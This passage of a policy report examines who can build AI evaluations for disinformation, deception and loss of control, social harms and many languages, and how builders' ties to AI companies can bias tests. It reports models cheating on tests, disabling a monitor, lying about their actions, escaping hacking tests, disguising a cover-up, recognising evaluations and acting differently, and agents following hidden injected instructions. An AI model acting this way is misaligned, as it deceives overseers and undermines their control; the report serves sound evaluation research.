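Thurnherr and colleagues name disinformation as a risk that needs evaluations, but they don't work through an example. The table below is this report's own application of their two-step sort.

| | Willingness to write propaganda | Effect on people | Reach of real campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main skills | Knowledge of propaganda and local politics | Experimental social science | Investigation and data analysis |
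| Sensitive information | Little | Participants' personal data | Private chats, platform data and perhaps intelligence |
| Access | Ordinary account | Ordinary account or open-weight model | AI companies' logs and platforms' records |
| Cost | Low, except for monitoring | Moderate | Probably high |
| Ease of checking | High | Fairly high if the data are public | Low |
| Capable builders | Almost all kinds | Universities, government institutes, AI companies and well-funded nonprofits | No organisation alone |
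| Most suitable builders | Several universities and nonprofits | Universities, alone or with a government institute | A joint team led by independent researchers |

For willingness tests, the first step rules out almost no organisations, so the choice between them depends on independence. Governments could fund several groups with different political outlooks and let each choose its own claims. If a model did badly on all their tests, it would be hard to blame the result on one builder's politics. AI companies should run such tests too, and outsiders can easily check the results by repeating the prompts.

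Universities have the right skills and established ethics boards for persuasion experiments. A government institute can add money and computing, as AISI did, while its academic partners choose the issues and publish the data. Before an election, when speed may matter more, a company or institute could reuse a published design, since AISI's researchers have released their code and Google DeepMind has released its test materials.

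No organisation can measure the reach of AI-assisted disinformation alone, because doing so requires both AI companies' chat logs and social media platforms' data. Each kind of company has only its own records, and academics usually have neither. A law could require both to give a small group of independent researchers secure access to records of suspected campaigns, with strict limits on private conversations. The researchers could then decide how to compare the records and publish totals without exposing individual users.

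The memo's criteria need one change for this subject. They rely on public bodies to offset private builders' conflicts of interest, but the government may have its own conflict of interest when the subject is disinformation. It should therefore fund tests of political content without choosing which claims the tests treat as false.

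## Who can build tests for deception and loss of control?

Tests for deception and loss of control look for harmful things a model might do without anyone asking, whereas tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and propaganda mostly measure what a person could do with a model's help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes loss of control as an outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Nobody can safely test for that outcome directly, so test builders look for behaviour and abilities that could lead to it.

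Apollo defines deception as an AI agent knowingly and secretly pursuing an unwanted goal by giving its user or developer a false belief, for instance by faking experimental results. Cheating, also called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Agents can also exceed their permissions, as some did in 2026 when they escaped from hacking tests. Test builders also measure how long a task a model can finish by itself. Long autonomous work is often useful, but they measure it because a model that loses track after ten minutes couldn't do much damage on its own.

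### A small group of experts

The people who know most about how language models deceive people or cheat are AI researchers who have read a great many records of what models did. No older profession studies this, so a builder can't hire experts from outside AI and teach them about it, as it can with virologists and security consultants. The researchers work mainly at AI companies, a few nonprofits, government institutes and some universities. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers.

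Building tests for deception and loss of control requires no state secrets, and a simple test can be cheap to start. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a single-author paper, tested 13 leading models on tasks that give an agent natural chances to take shortcuts, such as skipping a check or inferring the answer from nearby data. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, cites Thaman's finding that in 72% of cheating episodes the model wrote out a justification.

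### How METR measures task length

METR's best-known test estimates a model's time horizon, the measure of task length that the UK institute also uses for hacking. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced this measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a later version. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve:

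P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1 and the horizon is four hours, it has an 80% chance on a one-hour task. The curve describes an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks around that length it solved about a third every time, another third never, and the rest sometimes.

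Testing a new model takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff have to choose the model's tools, restart failed runs and check suspicious successes by hand.

Keeping the test hard enough has become a bigger problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for the last figure was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

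*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

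At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach about 400 hours within a year. Paying three people an assumed $100 an hour to attempt one 400-hour task would cost METR $120,000 and take ten weeks. So METR will probably have to rely more on estimated times, which are cheaper but easier to get wrong.

AI can't yet do this design work for METR. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Deciding what to test and how still takes people from a small field.

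Cheating can also spoil measurements of ability. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considers none of these figures reliable. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw reasoning, which probably made the cheating easier to identify.

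### How Apollo Research tests for deception

Apollo Research tests agents in situations where deception would help them reach a goal. Its best-known tests look for scheming, which Meinke defines in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* as covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while hiding true abilities and objectives. In Apollo's early experiments, Claude 3 Opus disabled a monitoring system after the testers gave it a misaligned goal. When the testers questioned OpenAI's o1 afterwards, it lied about what it had done in over 85% of cases.

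A test like this needs far less engineering than a simulated company network. The difficult part is writing a situation where deception would help the model reach its goal, without more or less instructing it to deceive. If the testers tell a model to achieve its goal at any cost, a sceptic can reasonably say that it was following orders. Such a test can still show that a model is able to scheme, but it is weak evidence that the model would do so in ordinary use.

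AI companies now let Apollo Research test some models before release. Its *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage among the behaviours Apollo looked for in GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than recent OpenAI models and unfinished versions. This comparison reassures people only if they already trust the older models.

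### Counting how often models cheat

Cheating is easier to score than deception because the builder can state the rules in advance and check whether the agent broke them. Gray Swan, a commercial evaluator, launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026 that includes a cheating test with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

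A rate of 0.8% is about one run in 125, so Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Gray Swan and Nvidia jointly introduced 12 of the tracker's 17 tests. Nvidia's models were among the worst for cheating, so the partnership did not get them a favourable result.

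The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a similar test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating, the lowest in the index. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was next lowest at 39%, and Grok was at 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated almost three times as often in CheatBench as in Gray Swan's scenarios, presumably because the builders chose different tasks or defined cheating differently. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says a simple instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the problem.

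A buyer can use either test to compare models, but shouldn't expect to see the same percentage in its own business. If a model does badly on both tests, however, one builder's design choices are unlikely to be the only reason.

Government institutes can look for cheating in the records of tests they have already run. NIST searched old test records with an automated tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating the tool reported. The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It also uses an AI model to read the records, and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the model may miss some cases. The Decoder reported that all the leading models the institute examined had tried to cheat on hacking tests.

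Universities can help by finding loopholes in tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, identifies eight recurring flaws in tests for agents and turns them into a checklist for builders. The team also made a program that uses coding agents to search a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work. Almost any builder could use such a tool before publishing a test.

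### What AI companies have built

OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also has "auditing agents", AI systems that search for misbehaviour. Anthropic runs automated behaviour audits too, in which AI models put the model under test in many situations and grade its behaviour. These audits cover far more situations than a team of people could, but they may miss problems that the auditing model doesn't recognise.

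Google DeepMind has built tests of whether a model is able to scheme. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) present five tests of whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and 11 of whether it can reason about its own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. None of the models they tested reached a concerning level. The argument is useful while models try to pass the tests and fail, but it can't show that a more capable model is safe.

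Companies also have records of their models' activity. After the break-outs from its hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and non-hacking tests. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An outsider could design a similar search, but would need the company's permission and computing power to run it.

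METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller collection of real cases. Its three sources include METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it, which contributed 18 incidents. In 25 of the cases, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. Builders without company records could base scenarios on cases like these.

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI (2025) says the exchange included scheming tests from its work with Apollo. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks,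 while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

A rival company has the staff, computing and experience to build good tests, and little reason to be lenient. It might have a reason to be harsh, but each company in this exchange knew that the other would publish results about its models too. The larger limitation is that the exchange covered models already on sale, so it came too late to affect their release. Companies would probably be much less willing to show a competitor an unfinished model.

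### When models recognise a test

All these tests become less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), gave rates of evaluation awareness of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models.

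The highest figure comes from the UK government. AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 gave 43%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The two figures measure different things:

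| Model | What the testers counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model mentions that it may be in a test | 0.8% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of awareness that the model doesn't mention | 6.5% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs of awareness that shape a choice | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness that shape a choice | 43% | cheema |
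| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | The model considers that it may be in an alignment evaluation | 96% | AI Security Institute |

A model may suspect a test and still behave as it normally would, so builders also need to know how much awareness changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, the testers will see misbehaviour in

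0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

of runs. In real use, if it suspected nothing, the rate would be about seven times as high. Those rates are invented, and cheema's complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives readers almost nothing from which to estimate the real ones.

Apollo and OpenAI have measured how an older model, o3, behaves differently when it reasons about being in a test. When they removed this reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They had to edit the model's reasoning to do this, which ordinary access doesn't allow.

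Without such an experiment, good behaviour is hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers recreated the UK institute's hacking incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

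Some test results are still useful even when models suspect they are being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is now strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks for some long-term goal beyond them. Misbehaviour during a test is also informative, because a model that suspected a test would usually have had a reason to behave well.

### Who can make a test realistic?

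Builders can try to make a test look like ordinary work. AIAIAI.FYI advises them to use realistic tool responses and data, because inconsistencies can reveal that it is a test. An invented company with three employees and 12 tidy emails probably won't convince a capable model. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and adds realistic computer systems. Longterm Wiki, a reference site written largely by AI, says that OpenAI found far lower awareness of being tested in tests based on real use than in its usual pre-release tests.

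AI companies have an advantage in building tests for deception and loss of control because they hold transcripts they can use to write convincing scenarios. Outsiders could write such scenarios from their own work, but a nonprofit with 25 technical staff has far less material than a company with hundreds of millions of records.

White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, also give the companies an advantage. During tests of Mythos Preview, an early version gave itself permission to edit a file and described its later clean-up as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that a tool for translating the model's internal activity into words labelled this tidying a "cleanup to avoid detection". Testers who saw only the model's words might have accepted its explanation.

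Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. If a company can make its model less aware of tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. The o3 experiment supports this rule, because outsiders who can't measure the effect of test awareness can't tell how much weight to give a clean result.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has had nearly equal access, but many evaluators still have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' capabilities, told NPR that companies often give evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, used five tasks and did not assess the model's alignment.

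### Why outside builders may still help

Leaving these tests to the companies would create a different weakness, because tests from one team tend to share features, such as the same style of instructions, similar fictional firms and a convenient chance to misbehave near the end. A model trained on many of that team's scenarios could learn to recognise the next one. Outside builders with different backgrounds are likely to write more varied scenarios. OpenAI made a similar argument for the 2025 exchange, saying that it helped to test models against "new and challenging scenarios".

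The argument is plausible, but more builders don't guarantee better tests. Ten groups could each make an obviously artificial scenario, and a model might recognise all of them as tests. Outsiders get short notice, which makes this worse by encouraging them to reuse old scenarios. An AI company could check how much variety helps by measuring how often the same model recognises tests from different builders.

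The most promising arrangement is for outsiders to write the scenarios and keep them private until the test, while the company supplies realistic systems and white-box tools. OpenAI has also tried paying for ideas from a wider group through a $500,000 public red-teaming challenge. A psychologist or fraud investigator who doesn't know how to run an agent could still suggest a tempting situation that AI researchers would miss. Someone with the company's access would still need to check that the model treats the situation as real.

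Academics and independent researchers can repeat the o3 experiment on open-weight models, whose reasoning they can edit freely, though the effect may be larger or smaller in the strongest closed models. Judging by Thaman's benchmark, one person with access to commercial models can already build a useful test of ordinary cheating.

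## Who can build tests of social harms and tests in more languages?

A model can harm people even when nobody uses it for anything dangerous. It may repeat stereotypes about an ethnic group, work badly in a minority language or reveal someone's private details. Its developer may also have used a lot of electricity, or paid people poorly to label disturbing text. Anyone with an account can test what a model writes, but outsiders can't see a company's electricity bills or contracts. A team that knows little about a country may not recognise which answers would do harm there.

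### What developers report and what outsiders test

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what AI developers publish about these harms with what others publish about the same models. They collected 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 sources published later. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers found these 211 mainly by searching for peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards.

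Volunteers scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A source got 0 if it reported nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

The comparison puts developers at a disadvantage, because a release report got a 0 for every subject it left out, whereas a third-party paper entered the dataset only for the subjects it had tested. Going by the published figures, release reports averaged about 1.7 on the subjects they did cover. So developers do explain their tests less fully than third parties, but roughly half of the gap in scores comes from subjects their reports don't mention.

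In the table, a third-party result means one source's findings on one version of a model.

| Kind of impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Harmful or culturally sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
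| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Outside evaluators do the most work on bias, harmful content and unequal performance, which they can usually test by sending a model prompts and analysing its answers. A university can do this with an ordinary account and a modest budget. But outside evaluators mostly choose well-known American and Chinese models, so a model that matters only in a smaller country may get no outside scrutiny.

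In a statistical model that adjusted for the type of developer, its country and the year, third-party work had from 9 to more than 100 times the odds of a higher score, depending on the subject. The paper's main text reports this result for all seven subjects, but its tables support it for only six, because no third-party source covered labour.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, seven of them in the US. One at a for-profit company said that developers often run these tests only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Harmful content gets more attention because it is easier to measure and an offensive answer can embarrass a company.

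Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but developers' reports are consistent with them. Many developers evidently knew how to report on bias and environmental impact, but stopped. Meta published detailed bias tests for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but only vague remarks for its most recent model in the dataset. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025.

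The scores measure how fully a source describes its test, not how good the test is, so a badly designed bias test could earn a 3. Some co-authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the dataset, though they applied the same scoring rules to those.

### What only a company can disclose

To work out the environmental impact of training a model, a builder needs to know how much computing the developer used and where, because some electricity grids are much dirtier than others. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's postcode. A developer that wants to publish an honest figure may therefore need its computing provider's help.

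Outsiders can run an open-weight model on their own machines and measure how much electricity it uses. This may be why the dataset has 18 third-party environmental results for Google, which has published the weights of some models, and none for Anthropic, which hadn't published any. The dataset also has none for DeepSeek, whose models are open, so access can't be the whole explanation. Measuring a finished model also doesn't show how much energy went into training it.

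Data work is harder still for outsiders to examine. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned the people who label training data or moderate content. Researchers can interview these workers and judge their jobs against the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles. But the developer knows how many people did the work, in which countries and for which tasks. The zero in the table may understate what outsiders have done, because a search for academic papers and leaderboards would probably have missed an investigation by journalists or a union.

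When a company holds the facts a test needs, an independent group could still decide what to measure and how, and the company could supply the figures. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard reporting templates and shared public tools for recording energy use, which would also help small developers that lack the resources to develop their own method. Companies also need to supply the figures promptly. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about 18 months after releasing it, when many customers had already chosen a model.

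### Why local knowledge is scarce

Reuel and colleagues looked at effects that a developer can assess before anyone puts the model to a particular use. They left out effects such as growing inequality or loss of trust, which belong to the outer layers of Weidinger and colleagues' scheme. To test for these effects, a builder needs to know the setting where people use the model. A teacher knows which mistakes pupils won't notice, and an employer knows which applicants its hiring process has overlooked before. A central team of engineers could ask them, but would first have to realise that it needed to.

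The people a test is about can also spot a flaw in its design. Reuel and colleagues give the example of bias tests that cover only men and women. These tests leave out non-binary people, however carefully the builder runs them.

Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied ultrasound scans of 120 patients for a University of Barcelona study, which tested whether an image model trained on Spanish data would work elsewhere. After the team adapted the model with data from a few local patients, it became highly accurate on the African scans. The computing was cheap because the study ran on one consumer graphics card, according to Adan and colleagues, but the team couldn't have produced the scans by itself.

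Local experts can also see what a test leaves out. Kenyan researchers at the firm Qhala criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. They proposed a replacement based on published treatment guidelines but did not run it.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google tried to do without local partners. None of them had an African affiliation, and they took information about herbal remedies in ten African countries from medical papers and World Health Organization guidelines. This costs less than a partnership with a dozen clinics, but it is limited to information that has already been written down.

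### Native speakers and the joint government tests

Government institutes have tried to pool their knowledge of languages in three joint tests, run through the ten-member international network that wrote the *Best Practice* guidance. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, which did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

In February 2025, the institutes ran a larger exercise, translating more than 6,000 prompts and testing two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside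 English, especially against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages, so test builders can't assume that models are safest in English.

The exercise showed how much a literal translation can miss. Canada's institute handled Cantonese, which the translation software kept confusing with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rework the text heavily. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless there. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would be impolite, the models tended to avoid one. A scoring program that only searches for "I can't help with that" would misclassify those answers.

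One native speaker isn't enough to judge the answers, either. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Most languages in the exercise had few annotators, so small differences between languages are hard to trust.

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden harmful instruction, or left out information it needed to act safely. A large closed model behaved acceptably in about 46% of runs, and a smaller open-weight model in about 23%. Many of the failures were technical and unrelated to safety.

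Agent tests are much harder to translate than questions. The institutes had to translate 1,200 tasks and about 1,000 simulated tools, and decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent fails because of the translation error rather than a lack of ability. The work therefore needs people who know both the language and the software, and they are far fewer than good translators.

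Some disagreements had no technical fix. For example, the annotators had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Kenya's institute found that the stronger model would compile patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. It called for models that better fit regional expectations about privacy.

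### Where automatic scoring failed

Human annotation is slow, so the institutes also had AI models judge the answers. In the February exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers) and Telugu (15.0%). A common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Judging agents was harder. One AI judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both judges were usually too lenient. In some runs, for example, a judge passed an agent that had started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question.

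People passed only about 35% of the Kiswahili runs, so a program that failed every run would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. The two AI judges did worse, disagreeing with them 38% and 42% of the time. Australia's chapter on Mandarin reports even higher disagreement rates, up to 65% for one judge on leaks, apparently because they include runs that people had marked as impossible to assess.

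Builders therefore have to check an AI judge separately in each language, so local universities and institutes have an important job even when someone else wrote the test.

### Who controls an evaluation?

Adan and colleagues ask whether people who contribute to a test also have any power over it. They separate two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to choose the harms, tasks and scoring rules, and to lead the analysis. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, money and model access the test depends on. They also look at the terms on which a team gets its resources, whether those resources are good enough, and how independent the team is. A fully independent team can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue its work afterwards without anyone's permission.

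They applied this framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025 and found three patterns:

| Pattern | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in two joint government tests; the Barcelona ultrasound study; the Georgia Tech study | None or minimal for Kenya, not assessed for the others |
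| Dependent innovation | African teams | Outsiders, or no resources used | Uhura; AfroBench; IrokoBench; Qhala's critique; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | Partial, or limited to analysis |
| Constrained independence | African teams | African teams, fully or partly | Sunbird AI; SAfriSenti; Lelapa AI | High for Sunbird and SAfriSenti, partial for Lelapa |

Research communities can build tests in more languages, but they may depend on outside support to do it. For Uhura, the African research community Masakhane translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its results independently, but it could not have repeated the test if the companies had withdrawn access. IrokoBench, which covers 17 African languages, depended on five short-term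 grants and credit schemes.

The two most independent projects were cheap. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu with about 20 hours on high-end processors, paid for by a foundation grant. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, with their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer labellers. However, both teams evaluated models they had trained or adapted themselves. A group that wants to test the latest closed model can't be as independent, even if it buys its own processors, because it still needs the company's permission.

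### Kenya, Canada and the lead institutes

Adan and colleagues suspected these patterns might simply reflect a shortage of money in Africa, so they recorded what each of the network's ten institutes did in the three joint tests. The US did not take part in the last test, which left 29 records.

Singapore and the UK led part of every exercise. The US helped lead the pilot, and Japan helped lead the February exercise. Australia, France, Korea and the EU's AI Office never led an exercise, but they and the leaders all ran models at least once. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in July. The UK now also coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

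Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model. Kenya's role grew between exercises, from annotating and analysing Kiswahili answers to writing ten new fraud tasks, about 6% of the July total. Canada translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analysis for both. Canada is a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, so a lack of money can't fully explain why some institutes contribute without running models.

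Being able to run models made a practical difference. French staff noticed that the AI judges had instructions to work out what kind of task they were looking at, which the testers already knew. France's institute wrote simpler instructions and tried them in a complete run on a model it hosted itself. Kenya's institute also found problems with the judges and recommended fine-tuning them for languages like Kiswahili, but there is no record that it could try this.

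### How much does control matter?

Adan and colleagues cautiously report that African teams with design authority alone never had more than partial independence. They define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat a test, so a team without control over its resources could hardly have scored high. The evidence is also thin, because only four African-led teams ran models without full control of their resources, and two of the twelve projects are Kenya's roles in the joint tests, which also appear in the other dataset.

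The institutes may also have chosen their roles. Canada, for example, might have preferred to lend its linguists and leave the engineering to Singapore. The published reports don't show whether they did, and may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how the institutes divided the work.

They also observe that the July judges did worst on the languages of participants with the least control, though they don't claim that one caused the other. The February results weaken the evidence for even a correlation. Japan helped lead that exercise, yet the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement.

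Control of a test still matters to an institute that wants to repeat it on later models. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including the scoring, and receive its own access to the models.

Publishing the materials would achieve part of this more cheaply. The prompts and scoring measures from the February exercise are public, and both models had open weights, so Kenya's institute could repeat it on rented computers without asking anyone. The July exercise is much harder to repeat, because one of the two agents was a closed model and the report doesn't name either.

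## Do builders' ties to AI companies bias their tests?

A company that pays for a test, supplies the model or employs the builders can influence the result without anyone lying. Choosing which questions to include or how long the model may work may be enough. There is good evidence that such ties are common and that such choices change scores, but much less that evaluators have softened a result to please a company, partly because outsiders would rarely see it happen.

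### How a tie could affect a result

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were run internally by AI companies. Some of the outside evaluators received money from the developers they helped evaluate.

A company that grades itself can pick easy tasks, put little effort into elicitation or read an unclear result generously. Its incentive depends on the test, because a high mathematics score helps sell a model, while a low score on weapons makes it easier to release. OpenAI, for example, advertised GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC Prize's games but not its lower score with ARC Prize's standard software. Anthropic's public risk report, by contrast, understated how much AI development had sped up. Neither case proves that the company intended to mislead.

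An outside evaluator that a company pays may worry about losing the client. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

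The best experimental evidence comes from environmental auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI evaluators, so the size of the effect in AI is unknown.

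An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports on METR and Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. They admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their findings. This is probably the clearest direct evidence of pressure on an AI evaluator. METR takes no money from AI companies, so refusing payment evidently doesn't remove the pressure.

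Some staff also have personal ties to AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares straight away, and that evaluators may hope for a job at a company they assess. Curi reports that one Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Nobody has shown that these potential conflicts changed a finding.

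Company employees may also become wary of talking to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

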